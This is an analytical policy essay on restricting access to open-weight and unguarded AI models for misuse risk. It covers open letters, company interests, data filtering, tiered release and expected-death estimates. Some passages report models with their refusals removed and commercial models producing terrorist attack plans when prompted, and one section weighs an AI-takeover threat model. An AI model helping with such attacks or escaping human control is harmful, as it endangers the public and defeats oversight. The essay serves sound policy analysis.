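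The letter had 25 signatories at its launch. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), gives the figure as 35 in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which is the same text with later signatories.

The signatories want the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. They argue that open models strengthen competition and help defenders as well as attackers. They oppose prohibition but concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace.

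The word "premature" makes the letter easy to sign, since hardly anyone favours premature restrictions. A company could sign it without contradicting the view, held by 84% of specialists in GovAI's survey, that powerful models should not be open-sourced unless companies can show it is safe.

The signatures also belong to companies and organisations. They show what managers were willing to say in public, which may differ from what a security researcher or biologist on the staff thinks. Cyberattack is the only kind of misuse the letter discusses in any detail. It doesn't mention biological weapons, the main subject of the expert forecasts.

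Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied, denying that the company had ever advocated a ban and calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he thought that open-weight models "potentially present a higher risk than closed models", for much the same reasons that the signatories had conceded. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce this risk, because attacks are unlikely to come from legitimate American businesses. Instead, he wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

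Both sides therefore agreed that publishing weights can add risk, and neither supported a blanket ban on open weights. They disagreed about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic also wanted testing to be required by law, which the letter does not propose.

### Who benefits from open weights

A company's position on open weights often follows from how it makes money, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The table lists the most obvious commercial interests, though most of these companies have several.

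| Company | What it sells | Likely effect of more open models | The letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Dell | Chips and computers | More customers who run their own models | Signed |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Nothing directly; they invest in startups | Cheaper models for those startups | Signed |
| Hugging Face | Services around shared models | More models and users | Signed |
| Google, OpenAI | Mostly closed models | Pressure on prices | Signed after the launch |
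| Anthropic | Closed models | Pressure on prices | Did not sign |

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics accused Anthropic of trying to shield its business from competition, which Amodei denied. Amodei also called for an end to sales of powerful chips to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Both measures would help Anthropic by slowing down some of its cheapest rivals. Nvidia stands to gain from chip exports, and the letter it promoted defends distillation as a legitimate technique while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful uses.

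Mozilla has a stake as well. Krikorian says that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn only 4% of the money, and notes that the loudest safety arguments appeared around the time models became cheap. He doesn't consider the timing evidence of a conspiracy. Models also became more capable over the same period, which could explain it.

Google and OpenAI don't fit the pattern. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that both signed the letter even though they depend on selling closed models, as Anthropic does. Each also publishes some open-weight models, and signing had little downside for them because the letter doesn't require its signatories to do anything.

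A company's concessions are more informative than its main argument. Nvidia had no commercial reason to admit that open weights carry distinct risks, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to agree that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. Non-profits and academics have interests too, since safety groups raise money partly by warning of danger and many university researchers need downloadable weights for their work.

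### What scientists have asked for

No group of scientists or biosecurity specialists appears to have published a direct reply to the July letter. Public statements by such groups on AI and biology mostly call for controls on DNA or data, or for safeguards in general terms.

On 4 June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and others asked Congress in a letter to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, as TechNews' *AI 生物安全威脅引發業界共識* (2026) reports. According to techyes (2026), well-known scientists and national security experts also signed, as did executives of two large DNA sellers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, reportedly organised the letter.

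It was easy for the AI companies to ask for this rule, because other businesses would have to follow it. The DNA sellers would have to follow it themselves, although any that already check their orders would gain if their competitors had to bear the same cost. Microsoft signed both this letter and the one on open weights, while Anthropic signed only this one. So companies that disagree about open models can still agree that AI makes biological attacks a more serious concern, and that DNA sellers are a good place to stop them.

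Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities have instead called in the journal *Science* for controls on access to biological data that could enable AI systems to design deadly viruses, Times Kuwait reports. If developers could not train on such data, their models would be less dangerous even without safeguards, so this proposal would reduce the risk from raw models without limiting who can download them.

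In July 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published a broader appeal from biosecurity experts for governance mechanisms and technical guardrails (NTI, 2025). The experts warn that an engineered agent could do as much damage as COVID-19, or much more. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

In an earlier letter, scientists who use AI to design proteins supported open access in general but recognised a need to restrict AI systems with unresolved risks, according to The Decoder. Restrictions could make their work harder, so their willingness to accept some is fairly persuasive. However, the letter was about specialised biological tools, and they may think differently about general language models.

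*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 1,324 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They were concerned about AI that speeds up the creation of more powerful AI, not about who can download a model, though the letter can look like an answer to the technology companies.

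### From 2024 to late 2026

Official assessments of the potential danger have changed a good deal since 2024, when the NTIA found that no model gave people more help with weapons than the internet did. By July 2026 the Singapore agenda reported that models had surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that users could consistently get around the safeguards. In September, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* noted that AI developers and government institutes in Britain and America treated a major terrorist attack aided by AI as "a credible concern".

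The gap between open models and the best closed ones has also narrowed. In his 2024 analysis, Ball estimated that open models took 12 to 18 months to catch up, and argued that this delay struck a reasonable balance between openness and safety. The Singapore agenda puts the lag at three to 12 months, depending on the ability. A shorter lag weakens Ball's argument because it gives defenders less time to prepare.

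Governments have begun to test open models before the weights come out, roughly the kind of monitoring the NTIA recommended. On 23 July 2026 the British and American AI institutes published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations. The institutes could warn people about the model, but they had no power to stop a Chinese company from publishing it. Özcan and colleagues had found that the countries they examined had no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

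China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that the options included not releasing the models publicly. Governments may want such limits for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as keeping an advantage over a rival, so their interest in restrictions is weak evidence of what experts think about the risk.

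Few of the people behind these texts have publicly reversed their position, and they wouldn't need to in order to support restrictions now. The NTIA had left room for restrictions if the evidence changed, and the Carnegie paper accepted that some future models might need them. Someone who signed that paper in 2024 could oppose publishing the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra today and still stand by everything in it.

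## The argument for restricting access, premise by premise

People who want to restrict access to raw models mostly rely on the same argument, though they seldom write out every step. By restriction they usually mean that developers should not publish the weights of their most capable models or offer the public a version without safeguards. The argument has six premises:

1. Raw models hold knowledge or skill that is useful for grave harm.
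2. Without safeguards, people who want that help can get it.
3. The help adds to what those people already have.
4. Some of them would try to cause such harm, and other barriers would not stop them all.
5. Restriction would keep raw models from them, or at least delay them.
6. The harm averted outweighs what everyone else loses.

Premises 1 to 4 together make up the claim that unrestricted access raises the risk of misuse. Premises 5 and 6 are about whether restriction would work and whether it would be worth the losses.

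Someone who is 80% sure of each of the six premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 26% sure that all six are true (0.8⁶). But a 26% chance of preventing a disaster can still justify a precaution that imposes little burden. Most of the premises can also be partly true, or true for some kinds of harm but not others.

### Can developers leave the dangerous knowledge out?

Few specialists now dispute that capable models have knowledge or skills that could help someone cause grave harm. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues described a broad consensus that future models would very probably help motivated people of average expertise, in fields ranging from pathogens to automated cyberattacks. Since then, Anthropic has judged that one of its models could help people make known weapons, and two OpenAI models have broken into AISI's hardest test network.

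The best objection to premise 1 is that developers can remove hazardous material, such as detailed work on dangerous viruses, from the pretraining text before training starts. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights and only makes the model less likely to use it, so a little further training undoes the effect. A model that never trained on the material has much less hazardous knowledge for further training to recover.

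*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) compares how well filtering the training data and adding protections after pretraining hold up when somebody deliberately retrains a model for harm. The best protections added after pretraining resist a few dozen steps of retraining, or a couple of hundred at most, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. In a study by Casper and other researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, filtering the data made a model about ten times as resistant as those protections did. Casper calls the result a proof of concept.

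Filtering the training data has lasted better than the alternatives, but it only slows people down. Anyone who has the removed data can train the model on it, as somebody did with the biology model Evo within a month of its release.

Filtering is also hard to do well at a large scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a billion documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous. A filter that catches 99% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would miss 1,000 hazardous documents and remove about ten million harmless ones. Many of those would probably be ordinary biology that doctors and students want the model to cover. A looser filter would keep more of the harmless documents but also let more hazardous ones through. Casper calls the relationship between a model's training documents and its abilities "pretty spooky", and nobody can say with much confidence which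 abilities a model will lose when developers remove a given set of documents.

Filtering training data works better against biological misuse than against hacking. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant. But finding a software flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix, so a model without that skill would be poor at programming.

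Experiments can settle much of this factual dispute. For now, outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has filtered anything. Casper and colleagues found little consistent or reliable reporting from the makers of popular open-weight models about their safety work. Filtering also does nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

### Getting the help out of the model

Premise 2 has the strongest support of the six, at least for open weights. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a test that Tech Against Terrorism ran on the major closed and open models. Open models with their refusals removed showed an "almost complete absence" of guardrails. Base models are awkward to use, but this is a small obstacle because thousands of ready-made alternatives follow instructions. The February 2026 post *AI Researchers and Executives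 Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that none of the usual defences are reliable once the weights are public.

Krikorian opposes heavy restrictions but supports the same premise by pointing out that one developer could use an open model to build a nurse-advice hotline and another could use the identical model to run a scam-call operation. Krikorian thinks the software around the model determines what it does. If so, whoever downloads the weights also decides which safeguards to keep. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-intentioned users unintentionally weakened a model's safety training just by adapting it to their own purposes.

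A better objection is that the word "without" in premise 2 matters little, because guarded models give the same help. According to Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported on 18 November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test.

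These results narrow the difference between a raw model and a guarded one, so restriction can achieve less, but they don't make premise 2 false. The companies can still repair their services after an embarrassing report and pass a suspicious customer's records to the police, while nobody can do either for a copy on a stranger's laptop. The size of the difference is a factual question, and it probably varies by subject, since SecureBio found that the filters on GPT-6.2 Astra stopped every request for help with getting past DNA checks.

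### Information, or skilled hands?

The strongest factual disagreement is over how much a model's help adds. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published evidence on biology and concluded that the language models of the time did not meaningfully raise the risk of an attack. They found four studies of whether such models help people plan an attack.

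| Study | Participants | Compared with the internet alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | 9 to 12 students | No | Possible help |
| RAND | 45 | Yes | No significant gain |
| OpenAI | 100 | Yes | No significant gain |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

Peppin and colleagues argue that a model adds little by repeating information that is mostly public already. They also argue that getting information is only an early part of an attack, because an attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and do laboratory work that takes training. They cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

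The history of terrorism gives this some support. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious cult, recruited scientists, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the crowded Tokyo subway killed only 13 people. The Combating Terrorism Center concludes that even terrorists with real scientific knowledge failed to build true weapons of mass destruction.

One reply is that people can have information without being able to act on it. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, compares would-be attackers to "vibe coders", people who can barely program but build working apps by describing what they want to an AI model. The programming manuals were always online, and the model made them usable. The comparison is good for hacking, where the model can do the work itself, but I think it is weaker for biology. A program that fails gives an error message within seconds, which the model can read before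 trying again. It may take days to see that a culture has failed, and a beginner may not be able to describe what went wrong. In the Active Site trial, beginners with models got further on many steps but were no more likely to finish the core tasks.

The figure of 30,000 is reassuring only as long as models can't substitute for training, because a sufficiently good model would remove the scarcity that makes the present look safe. If one person in a million would start an epidemic given the chance (an invented rate), a pool of 30,000 capable people contains 0.03 such people on average. If a much better model let three million people do the work, the same rate would give three.

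The review is dated because its studies tested models of about the GPT-4 generation. The samples were also small, so a real gain could have failed to reach statistical significance. Doctoral-level biologists have since written much better protocols with Anthropic's models than with the internet alone. Peppin and colleagues did not claim more than their evidence allowed. They called biological harm from AI a future risk rather than an immediate one, and wrote that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Some of them work at Cohere and Mistral, which publish model weights. Another, Casper, later co-wrote the Belfer Center's study of how a major AI-enabled attack might happen, which does not contradict the review.

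The facts are unclear enough that two people who have read the same studies can disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues open their conclusion with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Özcan and colleagues, by contrast, write that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety", and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

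### Would anyone try?

Premise 4 is about people rather than models. According to another article in CTC Sentinel (2026), terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and many of the threats analysts expected from new inventions remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it spreads through everyday software, with "cumulative rather than revolutionary" results. It predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important uses.

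If terrorists prefer simple methods, few may turn to exotic ones just because a model makes them slightly easier. But a downloaded language model is cheap, accessible and easy to adapt, so the same historical preference may lead terrorists to use AI while still steering them away from biological weapons. Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in 2025 and 2026. They said the group had begun using AI years earlier, and Juelich describes it as part of both combat and daily operations. This is good evidence that a very violent organisation will adopt the technology, but not that the group wants a pandemic.

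Breaking Defense (2026) concludes from this kind of evidence that AI companies should treat conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A model probably raises the chance of success less for a bombing than for an attempt to start an epidemic, but far more people attempt bombings, so the formula for expected harm multiplies the smaller increase by many more attempts.

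Because nobody can survey the attackers, the Belfer Center study instead makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. "Major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, thresholds that Casper says also appear in some laws on advanced AI. In an interview (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*), Casper predicted that the attack will probably involve biology, chemistry or hacking, areas that companies and government institutes already test. He also predicted that the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

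The prediction about the type of model is fairly safe, since it leaves out only closed models with good safeguards. Whether the attackers turn out to have used an open model or a closed one with weak safeguards matters a lot to the argument about access.

| What happens | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Attackers use a downloaded model with its safeguards removed | Premises 2 and 4 are right, and so is premise 3 if the model supplied something they lacked |
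| Attackers use a poorly guarded commercial service | Premise 4 is right, but keeping weights private would not have stopped them |
| Attackers get past a well-guarded commercial service | Casper's prediction is wrong, and safeguards protect people less than the argument assumes |
| Years pass without an attack while strong open models circulate | Premise 4 looks somewhat weaker |

Ten years without a disaster would be weak evidence that raw models don't raise the risk. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, the chance of ten years without one is 90%. If raw models have tripled the yearly chance to 3%, the chance of ten years without one is still 74%. The Belfer Center's lower threshold helps, because attacks that injure 50 people are more common than attacks that kill 10,000, so evidence about them would build up faster.

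Investigators may also find it harder to learn that an attacker used an open model. A commercial service keeps records, but a model run on a laptop may leave no trace once the owner destroys the machine. Publicly known cases will therefore probably over-represent closed services, which could make open models look safer than they are.

The disagreement over premise 4 is in principle factual, but the facts that would settle it would emerge only after an attack. Governments therefore have to decide how much to assume about people they can't observe, which makes this partly another dispute about the burden of proof.

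### Would restriction keep the models from them?

Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". As Krikorian summarises the argument, nobody can monitor the abuse of public weights or revoke access to them. Krikorian replies that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, because that power comes from the contract for a paid service, and "the people in Amodei's threat model were never customers". The companies that publish the strongest open weights, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot, are mostly beyond the US government's reach anyway. Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop.

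Only the objection that somebody else will publish the weights is strong, because the objection about revocation depends on it. A company can't revoke access from a person who has downloaded the weights. But if nobody published strong weights, that person would have to use a weaker model or become a customer of a company, which can monitor its customers and cut them off. If developers in several countries publish strong weights every few weeks, an American restriction mainly changes whose model the attacker uses.

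So much depends on how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. The estimates cover different abilities and dates.

| Estimate | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research institute, as cited by Özcan and colleagues | 2024 | 5 to 22 months, depending on the task |
| *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* | February 2026 | 6 to 12 months |
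| AISI, for hacking tasks | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| The Singapore research agenda | July 2026 | 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability |

The best current figure for the lag in hacking is four to seven months, and the lag could be longer in other fields. Petropoulos and colleagues expressed the gap as about 15% lower performance, but a percentage is a poor measure of danger. A model that scores 15% lower on a test might be nearly as useful to an attacker, or it might fail at a critical step.

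With a lag of this length, a restriction by the leading companies delays unrestricted access by months. Defenders of restriction reply that those months are valuable, and that a developer can still publish a withheld model that proves harmless but can't recall a published one that proves dangerous. This favours waiting whenever people will learn something in the meantime, for example from a laboratory trial of the new model. It doesn't favour waiting indefinitely, because the public goes without the model's benefits during the wait.

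The value of delaying a release depends on whether defenders use the time to prepare. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a public raw model would add 200 expected deaths a year until defenders finish a countermeasure that takes a year to build. If they start today and the developer holds the weights back for six months, the model is public for only half of that year, and the expected toll falls from 200 to 100. If they start only when the weights are released, the expected toll is still 200, because the delay postpones the deaths without preventing any.

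By restricting access, the company with the best model in the world can delay attackers for the whole lag, but a company whose model is no better than one people can already download usually achieves little.

Some people think open models will be irrelevant because they lag behind closed ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, guessed that a minor laboratory might publish a model in 2028 as good as the best closed model of February 2027. By then, Kokotajlo argued, governments would have an "army of superintelligences" that would probably find any terrorists who used the open model to build a bioweapon. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes this view and rejects it because it seems to assume that AI users across the world will be under surveillance within about two years. No country could set that up alone, and few people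 in AI are willing to call for it. An early form of the bioweapons risk has also appeared already, before any such army exists. Kokotajlo's guess put the open model at least ten months behind, which is longer than the gap AISI found in 2026, so defenders may have a shorter head start.

Premise 5 is also a factual claim, but it depends mostly on politics. It is much more plausible if China and the United States both withhold their strongest weights than if only one does. The Chinese government has discussed such limits with its own companies, so Krikorian's assumption that strong weights will keep coming from abroad could also prove wrong.

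### What everyone else would lose

Premise 6 is about whether the harm outweighs the benefits of openness, and people who agree on every fact could still disagree about it. Casper, who often warns about open weights, says it is hard to overstate how much good they do by spreading power and enabling safety research. With the weights, a researcher can look inside a model, retrain it, and test how it responds to attacks. A paid service allows little of this. Defenders can also use an open model to search their own software for flaws without sending the code to another company.

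Nobody has measured the economic benefit of open-weight models well, so Özcan and colleagues offer comparisons. A European Commission study put the value of open science to the EU economy at €65 billion to €95 billion a year, and another study estimated that open-source software contributes about 2.2% of national income worldwide in the long run. The number of open generative AI projects on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, nearly doubled in 2024, to about 150,000. These figures show that free tools can be worth a great deal, but not what a country would lose if people could use the most capable models only as a service while thousands of weaker ones stayed free.

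Other people worry mainly about the concentration of power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, objects to measures that reduce competition between AI providers or reserve advanced AI for "the blessed few". Its author accepts some restrictions for safety but wants them narrowly tailored to specific, measurable risks. Many people who fear open weights share this worry about power. The February post on underestimated risks calls open models an important public good and one of the few checks on the people who control the strongest AI, and its author does not support regulating them today.

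Breaking Defense warns that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to heavy-handed rules, including limits on distributing models, which would slow American companies and help China. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that a single serious misuse could turn the public against open models altogether. If they are right, someone who values openness has a reason to support restricting the most dangerous releases now.

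### An argument that accepts the deaths

The hardest challenge to premise 6 comes from people who accept nearly all the other premises. Their main fear is AI takeover, in which very capable systems escape human control. They grant that misuse of open models would kill many people, but argue that open models reduce the risk of takeover enough to make up for it. They say that outsiders can do better safety research with the weights, and that the public and governments can see more clearly what AI can do.

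A 2025 version of this argument includes an estimate that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with keeping such models behind good safeguards. Most of those deaths come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19. The estimate uses a COVID-19 death toll of about 30 million.

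The figures are not quite consistent. An added 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 with pandemics of that size would require an added chance of about 0.33%. The remaining 70,000 could come from a few much worse pandemics, or from early attacks that inspire imitators.

Expert forecasts are another way to check the figure of 100,000 expected deaths a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's first panel thought that a striking advance in AI would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths by about 1.2 percentage points. That increase would mean 100,000 expected deaths a year if the average such epidemic killed about eight million people, which is not absurd. But the later panel, which had seen the results of the Active Site trial, put the whole yearly risk at 0.2%. Even if raw models caused all of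 that risk, the average epidemic would have to kill 50 million people to produce the same figure. So the figure is within the range of expert opinion but towards the high end.

The argument assumes a roughly 30% chance of AI takeover, and that an expected 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people, will die from takeover and other AI disasters. By comparison, five years of open release at 100,000 deaths a year would kill 500,000 people. How much open release would have to reduce the larger risk to offset those deaths depends heavily on how large someone thinks that risk is.

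| Expected share of humanity killed by takeover and other AI disasters | Expected deaths | Reduction needed to offset 500,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 0.03% |
| 1% | 82 million | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 6% |

For someone who accepts the 20%, open weights have to reduce the larger danger by only one part in about 3,300. It is as easy to believe that they increase the danger by that much as that they reduce it, because outsiders can also use the weights to make AI more capable. The argument allows for this possibility but relies on the judgement that the benefit is probably larger. No experiment could detect an effect that small, or even show whether it is positive or negative. The conclusion therefore depends on multiplying 1.6 billion deaths by a tiny effect whose direction is a matter of judgement.

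The same reasoning goes against release if takeover is left out. If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, a range meant to include the wider economic damage of a pandemic, 100,000 deaths a year amount to a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise world income by about 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same model as a service would. The 2.2% figure for open-source software is higher, but it covers every free program in the world.

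Two of the argument's assumptions look weaker at the end of 2026. It compares open release with a world in which closed models have good safeguards, but the Government Accountability Office's results suggest that some don't. If so, open release causes fewer additional deaths, which helps the case for openness. The argument also assumes that models are below a certain level of ability. It becomes an argument against open weights once models can greatly speed up AI research, survive and spread without human help, or help experts develop new biological weapons.

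Even its supporters don't treat it as a reason to campaign for release, because the deaths are more certain than the benefit. They would also consider it an aggressive act for a company to publish such a model without the approval of some impartial body. They conclude only that people who worry most about takeover shouldn't spend their effort opposing open weights at this level of ability. This part of the dispute is about values, since someone who thinks it wrong to impose a large risk of death on people who never agreed to it will reject even that conclusion, whatever the arithmetic.

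Supporters of restricting access accept that open weights would matter much less if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

### Policies between open and closed

Most of the practical proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and each of them needs only some of the six premises.

| Policy | Premises it relies on most | What would defeat it |
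|---|---|---|
| Publish weights after filtering the training data | 1: the danger lies in knowledge that developers can remove | People put the knowledge back, or the danger is a general skill such as programming |
| Release by tiers | 1 and 3: tests can show which models add real danger | Tests miss the danger until after the release |
| Publish weights after a delay | 5: defenders use the time | Equal models appear from elsewhere, or nobody prepares |
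| Give weights only to verified users | 5: the weights don't leak | One user shares a copy |
| Keep part of the model on the company's computers | 2 and 5: the public part is of little use alone | People rebuild the missing part |
| Vetted access for researchers through a service | 6: most of the benefit doesn't require public weights | Vetting is slow, or it excludes critics and small groups |

Tiered release is the most developed of these. In Petropoulos and colleagues' version, evaluators would assess the risk of an open-weight model at its level of ability and decide whether it is safe to publish in current conditions or needs more safeguards first. More advanced systems would face stricter requirements. A model that is too dangerous to publish today might be safe once DNA suppliers check their orders and power companies have secured their networks. Petropoulos and colleagues want specialists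 in the fields most open to misuse to lead that kind of preparation.

The tiered scheme fits the evidence fairly well, since most open models are small and add little danger. Someone who rejects premise 3 for the models of 2025 could still accept tiers and expect all of those models to pass. But the tiers depend on accurate tests. Written biology tests predicted laboratory success badly and exaggerated the danger, while testing a model as published would miss what it can do after someone retrains it. Casper wants evaluators to have the weights before a release so that they can try retraining the model themselves.

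For the most dangerous fields, Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that only verified users with approved purposes might get the weights. They compare this to restricted access to medical databases. The comparison is useful, but a leak from a medical database harms the patients in it, while a single leaked copy of a model's weights would make the restrictions on that model pointless. A university that can protect patient records from most intruders may not be able to protect weights that several governments want.

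Casper describes a compromise in which the developer publishes some layers of the network and runs the others on its own computers. Users could then study and adapt much of the model, and the developer could still refuse service. Researchers have yet to make such splits secure, efficient and good enough to compete with fully open models. Casper also lists ways to trace models after release, such as marking each copy or identifying which published model was altered to make another. Tracing could show investigators where a dangerous copy came from, although it wouldn't let the developer recall that copy.

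Vetted access through a service requires the least agreement about how dangerous raw models are. People who doubt that the models add much risk lose little if researchers can already study them under supervision, and people who fear the worst can accept it because the weights are never released. It would preserve much of the benefit to safety research if researchers may query the model, retrain it, and examine its internal workings. It does much less for competition, for small companies, or for people who object to anyone controlling access.

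Restricting access also requires someone to decide who gets it. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, machine-learning researchers trusted scientific associations much more than the US government or any of the companies to shape AI in the public's interest. A company that vets applicants itself can turn away the researchers most likely to embarrass it, so people who object mainly to the company's power might accept the same scheme if an independent body made the decisions.
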